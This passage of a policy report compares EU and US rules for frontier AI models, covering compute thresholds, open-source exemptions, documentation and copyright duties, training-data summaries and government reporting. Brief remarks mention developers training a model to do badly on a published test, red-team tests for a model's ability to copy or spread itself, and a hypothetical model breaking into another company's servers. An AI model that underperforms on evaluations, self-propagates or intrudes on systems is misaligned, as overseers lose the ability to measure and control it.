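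No publicly known model seems to have passed the general threshold while the order was in force. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its dataset to pass it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty also covered planned training, so some developers may have had something to report earlier. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

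### Covered frontier models under the June 2026 order

The June 2026 order covers models based on their "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets no compute threshold. In the Federal Register text, Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and military network security, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The definition leaves out help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control, both of which the 2023 order's definition included.

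The voluntary framework that followed in August seems to use a different definition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that it applies only to closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's test leaves out. The limit to closed-source models also excludes open models that the order's wording would include. It is unclear how the NSA's classified threshold fits with this description.

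In September, a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summarised the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Coverage was still unresolved in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Companies outside the White House meetings know even less. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source developers fear that the dominant firms will shape the framework. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios, but they have no published rule to confirm this.

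### Three models compared

These three hypothetical language models show how the same model can have a different status under each regime. Each uses all its parameters for every token, and its training compute is approximated as six operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | AI Act | 2023 order, while in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | General-purpose model; systemic risk only if designated | No reporting, unless trained primarily on biological sequences |
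| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic-risk model | No reporting, unless trained primarily on biological sequences |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Presumed systemic-risk model | Reporting required |

The calculation doesn't show whether any of them is a covered frontier model. The largest is the most likely to be one, but it would qualify only if its developer keeps the weights private and it performs well enough on the NSA's tests.

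The middle model resembles Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose training compute Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses systemic risk, but its developer would have had no reporting duty under the 2023 order.

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a fraction of the parameters for each token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model activated 32 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than that of the 70-billion-parameter model and below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

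### Who counts as the developer

The company that trains a model is usually its "provider" under the AI Act. But a company that commissions a model from another company and releases it under its own name is the provider of that model. Hosting a model that someone else uploaded does not make a website its provider. For a model made by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

A company can also be a provider without offering its model to anyone. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. A developer that uses an unreleased model to run essential parts of its public chatbot might therefore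 have duties for that model as well as for the one behind the chatbot.

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. When the original developer does this, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the extra compute to the model's total. Any other company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

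For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission therefore expects, in its *General FAQ*, that the rule will apply to companies only in exceptional cases. Those companies have to document only their own changes and the data they added.

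Companies that cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model must use a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, the second limit corresponds to about 80 billion extra tokens. A developer that keeps its training compute secret may therefore leave its customers with a much lower limit.

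If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and its new provider takes on the extra duties. A modification can also put a smaller model above the systemic-risk threshold, because under the guidelines a model's total compute includes the compute used to produce any weights the developer builds on. If a company used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the 70-billion-parameter model further, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

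### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities, providing documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

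To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It cannot ban commercial use or require companies to obtain a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a user threshold, which would disqualify those models even though their weights are publicly available. The European Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

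The developer cannot charge for the model either. The Commission counts it as payment if the developer hosts the model only on a website that shows advertisements, or collects users' personal data for purposes other than security. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as people can use the open model without buying anything.

The exemption ends when a model is classified as posing systemic risk. The developer of an open model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP has the full set of duties unless it rebuts the presumption. The American framework, by contrast, excludes open models however capable they are. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework was never designed for advanced Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

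The exclusion of open-weight models is the weakest part of the American definition if the aim is to find dangerous cyber capabilities before criminals can use them, because developers cannot recall open weights. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that administration officials told AI companies in early August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

### Models released before August 2025

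The AI Act gives developers extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The later date can also apply to updates. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as a single model, and applies the transition period to all versions of that model. On that reading, a developer that released a model in June 2025 and has kept improving it has until August 2027 to comply. A developer that did a new large training run in 2026 had to comply from the day it released the resulting model.

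Developers of these older models do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" material, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. They must use their copyright policy and training-data summary to disclose and justify any such gaps. Developers therefore do not have to reconstruct records they never kept, but some older models will never meet the standard for new ones.

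### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out. Twelve developers made the 33 models, some of which, such as ByteDance's Doubao-pro, are aimed mainly at markets outside Europe. Many of the compute estimates are rough. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

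Developers released about 14 of these models a year from March 2023, when GPT-4 became the first, to mid-2025. At that rate, there would be a little over 50 by December 2026. The actual number will probably be higher, because the largest training runs have kept growing and more companies can afford to use 10^25 FLOP. A total of 50 to 100 seems reasonable, not counting fine-tuned versions.

Far fewer models had passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025. Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 models, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, though the figure for Claude was speculative. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It expected more than 200 by 2030.

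These numbers are why there is pressure to raise the EU threshold. Legislators chose 10^25 when only a few models were near it, and they intended the extra duties for the most advanced models. Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the figure by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch AI's list helps to explain France's interest, since it puts Mistral Large, from the leading French developer, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the current threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, also supported a revision.

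Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. The Digital Omnibus also seems to have left it unchanged, since De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, still gave 10^25 as the EU threshold a week after the amendment entered into force.

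Developers whose models are well behind the leaders now have to argue for exemptions case by case. A higher threshold would spare them this, but it would also exclude some capable, efficiently trained models, which the Commission would have to find and designate itself.

### Compute or capability

Developers can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, and the threshold is hard to evade completely because large training runs need expensive hardware. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, and two common techniques have made it less accurate.

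A distilled model can fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP even when the larger model that generated some of its training data is above it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by its own 400-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the text adds about 0.8 × 10^24. The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

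Reasoning at length before answering can greatly improve a model's answers, but this extra computation happens at run time and isn't training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It was much better at mathematics than the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends combining them with capability evaluations, exemptions and regular updates. The AI Act already partly does this, since a developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This approach deals with harmless large models better than with dangerous small ones, because the Commission has to notice a small model before it can designate it, and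 by then people may have been using the model for months.

A capability test measures dangerous abilities directly, so it can cover a small model that is good at hacking and exempt a large one that isn't. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, which makes it hard for developers to plan for the result. A secret threshold adds to the uncertainty. De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

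Under the June 2026 order, developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and officials may share their assessments. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to test their models' cyber capabilities themselves and to obtain security clearances for staff. These options suit large companies that already have testing teams and contacts in Washington better than they suit start-ups. Since the framework is voluntary, a developer that wrongly assumes its model is not covered has broken no law.

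Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on a published test and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. Officials could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A similar public threshold for AI could be a compute figure or a list of cyber tasks, and officials would run the classified tests only on models that meet it.

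A third approach is to regulate companies instead of individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers. A company could tell from its size or spending whether it was covered, and a new training technique would not take its models out of scope. But a small company could distil a dangerous model and remain exempt.

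## Documentation, training data and copyright

Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market have four documentation duties, regardless of how much compute they used. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, requires technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright compliance policy, and a public summary of the training content. Qualifying open-source models without systemic risk need only the policy and the summary. The US government asks for comparable documents only from companies that sell it language models, and those documents don't have to cover copyright.

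| Duty | Who can see the result | When the developer must update it | How long the developer must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | When the model changes | Ten years after release, under the Code of Practice |
| Information for companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | When the model changes | Ten years after release, under the Code of Practice |
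| Copyright policy | The developer's own staff, and the AI Office if it asks | Continuously, under the Code of Practice | No set period |
| Public summary of training content | Everyone | Every six months if new training data affects it, sooner after a major change | No set period, but each version should link to earlier ones |

### Technical documentation for the authorities

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* gives the minimum contents of the technical documentation, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A general description comes first, with the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and licence. The developer then has to explain how it made the model, including its training methods, its main design choices and the reasons for them. It must describe where the data came from, how it selected and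 cleaned the data, and how it checked for bias. It also records training compute, training time and energy consumption, which it can estimate from the compute if it has no measurements. Systemic-risk models need further material on testing and system architecture.

Developers that signed the Code of Practice document their models on a standard form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. It marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model, and the level of detail varies with the recipient. For example, the developer of a model with 400 billion parameters gives the AI Office that figure, to at least two significant digits, but tells companies that build on the model only that it has between 100 and 500 billion.

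The developer must complete the form by the time it places the model on the market, but doesn't have to file it anywhere. The AI Office must request the information, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Officials who receive the documents must keep trade secrets confidential. Keeping fewer copies reduces the risk of leaks, but a mistake in the documentation can go unnoticed for years if no official has a reason to ask for it.

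Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories revise the documentation whenever something relevant changes, for example when they release a new version of the model. They keep the old versions until ten years after the model's release. Article 53 of the AI Act only requires developers to keep the documentation up to date and sets no retention period.

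### Information for companies that build on the model

A company that uses a general-purpose model to screen job applicants has its own duties under the AI Act, and it cannot meet them without knowing something about the model. Article 53 therefore requires developers to give such companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* repeats much of the general description in Annex XI and adds practical details. The developer must explain how the model interacts with other hardware and software, what tools a company needs to integrate it, and how much input it accepts at once. It must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated that data. Compute and energy figures are not on the list.

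Signatories of the Code proactively give these companies the information, without a regulator having to act, and publish contact details for further questions. Signatories normally have 14 days to answer a company that needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act. Developers can still protect trade secrets, so a company may learn that the training data came partly from web crawling but not which websites the developer used.

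### How rightsholders opt out

Training a model involves copying huge numbers of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits such copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital content, if the person doing it has lawful access to the works. Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and should do so in machine-readable form for content on the public internet. After an opt-out, a commercial developer needs the rightsholder's permission to copy the work for training. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of.

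Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for identifying and honouring these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology. The most common form of reservation is robots.txt, a small text file at a standard address on a website. One line names a crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, and the next lists the parts of the site it should avoid. A newspaper can shut out OpenAI's training crawler by naming "GPTBot" and disallowing the whole site, while still admitting search engine crawlers. The file works only if the crawler's operator has programmed the crawler to obey it.

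The Code's copyright chapter contains the following rules for signatories that crawl the web, or have someone else do it for them:

- The crawler must read and follow robots.txt.
- It must also honour other machine-readable reservations, such as metadata in an image file, if they follow a recognised standard or if rightsholders widely use them and an EU-level process has broadly agreed on them.
- It must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers.
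- It must skip websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers.

Signatories also publish information about their crawlers so that website owners know which ones to block. They take steps to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted works, and their terms forbid using the models to infringe copyright.

Website owners also write reservations in ordinary language, usually in their terms of use, and it is less clear whether these are valid. In December 2025, an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture was in an AI training dataset. The photo agency's website prohibited automated copying in its terms, but the court was not satisfied that software in 2021 could have interpreted that prohibition. Today's language models can easily interpret terms of use, so the same wording might be valid against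 a more recent crawl.

The opt-out system has gaps. A robots.txt file protects a website rather than a work, so a photographer who blocks every crawler gains little if a fan has posted the same photos elsewhere. Metadata in the image file would solve this, but many platforms remove it when users upload pictures. Robots.txt also has no effect on copies that a developer has already made. OpenAI gives its crawling period for GPT-6 Astra as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but it only announced the name GPTBot in August 2023, so nobody could have blocked that crawler by name before then.

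Datasets collected by others are a further weak point, because the Code's crawler rules cover only crawling by a signatory or on its behalf. Many developers use Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free archive of web pages. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, but not Common Crawl's may still find its articles in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI says it also applies GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets where it has the relevant signals. Article 53's general duty to comply with copyright law still covers such datasets, but the Code gives developers little guidance on how to check them.

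Fortune reported in March 2025 that major copyright holders thought the third draft of the Code "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" when crawlers encounter their work. The final rules on paywalls and robots.txt are useful, but rightsholders still have to opt out themselves, often separately for each crawler.

### Complaints

Signatories must name a contact person for rightsholders and let them submit complaints electronically. Collecting societies and other organisations that represent many authors can complain on their behalf. A complaint must be precise and include supporting evidence. The developer must handle it diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time, unless it is clearly unfounded or repeats an earlier one from the same rightsholder.

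The Code sets no deadline in days and doesn't oblige the developer to remove a work from its training data or retrain a model. The AI Office checks that the developer has a policy and has published a proper summary, but it will not decide whether the developer copied a particular book. Disputes over individual works go to mediation or the national courts. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

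### Training outside Europe

Copyright law normally applies only within a country's territory, and most leading developers train their models in the United States. The preamble to the AI Act is meant to prevent developers from avoiding EU copyright rules by training outside the EU. Developers that place a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy regardless of where they trained it (Steptoe, 2024).

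This conflicts with the American position. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department told a New York court that AI training is fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. If the court agrees, OpenAI could lawfully train in the United States on articles whose European publishers have opted out, but it might still breach Article 53 by offering the resulting model in Europe. The rule on training abroad appears in Recital 106, which helps courts interpret the Act but does not itself create duties. A developer could therefore argue that Article 53 doesn't extend EU copyright law to copying in the United States.

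### What the public summary must contain

The copyright policy mostly stays inside the company. The public summary is meant to give rightsholders and others enough information to exercise their rights, and all developers must follow the same template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, and data of all kinds, whether or not it is under copyright. The level of detail depends on the source:

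- Overall size: one of three broad ranges for each type of data. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- Public datasets: the name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the rest. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used.
- Licensed data: whether the developer has licensing agreements with rightsholders, and for which types of data.
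- Other private datasets: names only if their use is already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- Crawled data: the crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of website, and a list of the most important domain names.
- User data: whether the developer trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services.
- Synthetic data: the names of any models on the market that generated it, and information about other models used.
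- Processing: how the developer respects opt-outs and removes illegal content.

The domain list is the most useful field for many rightsholders. It must cover the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content the developer scraped from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer scraped 5 million domains, it would have to name 500,000 of them, while a small company would have to name 1,000. Someone whose website isn't listed can ask the developer whether it used the site. The Commission recommends that developers answer in good faith but doesn't require them to.

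The developer must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the market, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

The template allows broad answers, as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows. In the summary, dated one day before the model's release on the EU market, OpenAI selects the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. For text, that range is anything above 10 trillion tokens, so readers cannot tell whether the total was closer to 11 trillion or 100 trillion. OpenAI names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not say which editions of the archive it used.

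Some of OpenAI's answers depart from the template. To the yes-or-no question about licensing agreements with rightsholders, it added a third box, "Other", and chose that, with a note about "broad partnerships". In the field for domain names, it listed categories such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but no websites. It answered "no" to training on users' interactions with the model and "yes" to training on data from its other products, which it said include ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user who read the "no" could easily conclude, wrongly, that OpenAI had not trained the model on ChatGPT data.

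Other answers are more informative. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, identifies its crawler, and describes how it handles robots.txt. A publisher can use the crawler details to block future crawling, but can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI has already copied its articles.

### Which developers have published summaries

Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content, a duty that has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released models later that year without a summary in the required form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched developers' websites, model pages and technical reports in January 2026. They found only four summaries, all from smaller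 developers or research projects, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Most of the large companies published their summaries shortly before the Commission could start imposing fines. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026 and its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July, although it had released GPT-5.2 the previous December. By 7 August, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Only one came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The running count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since reached 80, including summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

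The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't. Google has 14 of these, Anthropic six and OpenAI four, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual number of violations may be lower, because one summary can cover several versions of a model if they have the same training data. For example, OpenAI's published summary for GPT-5.6 Luna might also cover Sol if the two are closely related.

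### How researchers graded them

 

Blankvoort and colleagues in Dublin break the template into 242 questions for grading, such as whether the developer gave a crawler's name and whether the answer is clear. An evaluator gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and a second person checks the result. The researchers then average the points, giving important questions more weight, into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

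In the January sample, the Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document got 33% and 25%. Asked about its use of public data, Microsoft had replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* now has scores for 64 summaries, and the leading developers are mostly in the middle or lower half. These are some of the results, in per cent:

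| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Usefulness of the section on crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | 94 | 97 | 100 |
| Apertus v1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | 86 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 66 | 47 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 60 | 53 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58 | 49 | 24 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 57 | 51 | 39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 54 | 58 | 39 |
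| Muse Spark | Meta | 53 | 48 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 43 | 41 | 0 |

The scores for crawled data were low because, as the AI Accountability Lab found in August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Mistral had not named its crawlers either, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. The lab also criticised vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content.

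A poor grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and count the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that volunteer more information. The method also favours developers with simple training data. Bria, which trains its image models only on licensed data, could leave much of the template blank without losing points. However the template is graded, though, large developers that list only categories fall short of it, because it requires them to name the top 10% of domains.

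### Trade secrets and the level of detail

Developers have commercial reasons to disclose little about their training data. How they choose and mix it accounts for much of the difference in quality between models, and a competitor that knew the exact mixture could copy it without paying for the experiments. A detailed list would also help rightsholders decide whom to sue. Under the AI Act's preamble, the Commission should take trade secrets into account, so the template doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions of the mixture or list individual works.

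Rightsholders reply that the training data summaries are too coarse to be of much use. The European Federation of Journalists objects that developers have to reveal only the top 10% of scraped domains. A freelance journalist's own website is unlikely to be among them. A listed domain may not help much either, because a photographer who learns that a developer scraped a large photo-sharing site still doesn't know whether it took her pictures. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future criticises the broad size ranges, having proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets.

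The Commission replies that the Act requires a "summary", which its preamble describes as "generally comprehensive" but not technically detailed, and that a list of every work would go beyond this. This is a fair reading of the text, and critics who want such a list would need the Act changed. But that reading doesn't help developers that leave out the domains, because the Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it decided to require the list of domains. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have shown that a full summary is feasible, but they built their models around open data and have less to hide from competitors.

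Other critics doubt that more detail would be enough. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that the contents of a dataset reveal little about the practices and reasoning of the people who compiled it. Annex XI does require developers to record some of that reasoning, but only the authorities can ask to see it.

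### Documents for the US government

No US executive order makes developers publish documentation about their models. The nearest US equivalent to the EU's public summary rule is California's AB 2013, which has required summaries of training data since January 2026. A summary may tell an illustrator a dataset's source and collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI is challenging the law, and in November it asked a federal appeals court to block California from enforcing it against the company while the case continues.

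The federal government's documentation requirements come from Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued in July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets vendors show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), specifications, evaluations or other documents.

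The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned this into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They must obtain a basic set of documents from every language model vendor and can ask for more where they need it.

| What the agency obtains | Nearest EU requirement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The same item in Annexes XI and XII | Almost none |
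| Model, system or data cards, which describe training, risks and test results | The descriptions of training, data and testing in Annex XI | The memorandum sets no fixed fields for compute, energy or data sources |
| User guides and similar resources | The integration instructions in Annex XII | The American guides are for people using the product, the EU's for companies building one |
| A way for users to report answers that violate the two principles | The Code's contact point for copyright complaints | The complaints concern bias rather than copyright |
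| If the agency asks: details of training and system prompts that affect accuracy or neutrality | The design choices and training methods in Annex XI | The EU asks about the whole training process |
| If the agency asks: bias tests and their results | The evaluation results and bias checks in Annex XI | The American tests focus on political bias |
| If the agency asks: available controls, and changes made by resellers or other third parties | The EU form's field for models that a developer has built on | The American request also covers changes to the finished product |

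A developer that already publishes detailed model cards can meet most of the basic American requirements with its existing documents. Those documents would not satisfy the EU, because model cards usually include little information about where the training data came from. The developer also submits the American documents to the purchasing agency and has no duty to publish them. Like the AI Act, the order takes account of trade secrets, and agencies should avoid asking for model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

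A vendor that refuses to provide the documents can lose the chance to win a contract. If a vendor wins one and its model then violates the two principles, the agency must give it a reasonable period to fix the problem. After that, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for taking the model out of service. Under the memorandum, agencies must also make compliance a condition of payment, so a vendor that knowingly misdescribes its model could face a fraud claim.

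## Notifications and incident reports to governments

Developers provide technical documentation to officials only on request, but they must send governments some other information without being asked. Under the AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission when the model reaches the compute threshold, or when the developer learns that it will. The developer must also report serious incidents. Signatories of the Code of Practice send a further report when they release such a model. In the US, the 2023 executive order created a reporting scheme that covered training plans and test results rather than accidents. No federal scheme has replaced it.

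### What the 2023 order made companies report

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order, in the Federal Register text, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The reports had to cover:

- Training: current or planned work on such a model, and the physical and digital security that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
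- Weights: who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them.
- Test results: how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had not tested for one of these dangers had no results to report on it.

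The duty to report computing clusters covered more companies, including cloud firms that trained no models of their own. They had to report the location and total computing power of any large enough cluster. Officials could have used these reports as a rough check on developers, since a huge cluster with no declared training run might indicate an unreported one.

Section 4.2 did not mention accidents. A developer whose model had broken into another company's servers would have had to disclose the break-in only if it was part of a test result.

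### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The Defense Production Act protects such answers as confidential, so the public has not seen them.

The bureau's proposed rule of 11 September 2024, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly reports. Each report would have covered the past quarter and any activity planned for the following six months. Including planned activity was important because a large training run can fit inside one quarter, so a report on past activity alone could have arrived after the model was finished.

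Companies that had answered the survey would have had to report only additions and changes. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports confirming no changes, which takes almost two years. Companies would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposed subjects included other information on a model's safety and reliability, and on risks to national security, which was probably broad enough for officials to ask about an accident.

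The bureau kept the order's main threshold for models but narrowed the reporting duty for computing clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the new minimum network speed as 300 gigabits per second, three times the order's figure.

Because the rule rested on the Defense Production Act, the bureau had to justify it in terms of national defence. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the government needed to know whether American companies could supply them with reliable models that resisted attack. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use AI models to develop weapons. This reasoning supports questions about reliability and security quite well, but the link to defence supply is weaker for a model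 sold only as a consumer chatbot.

The bureau never completed the rule, mainly because of timing, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it only as a proposal. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the bureau still had to consider them and publish a final text. President Trump revoked the underlying order about three months after comments closed. In an order of 23 January 2025, he directed officials to review everything done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

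The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but not the legal power to do so. The bureau had relied on authority that an older order, Executive Order 13603, delegated to the Commerce Department. As long as section 705 of the Defense Production Act remains in force, a later administration could send developers a similar survey without a new statute.

### The Article 52 notice

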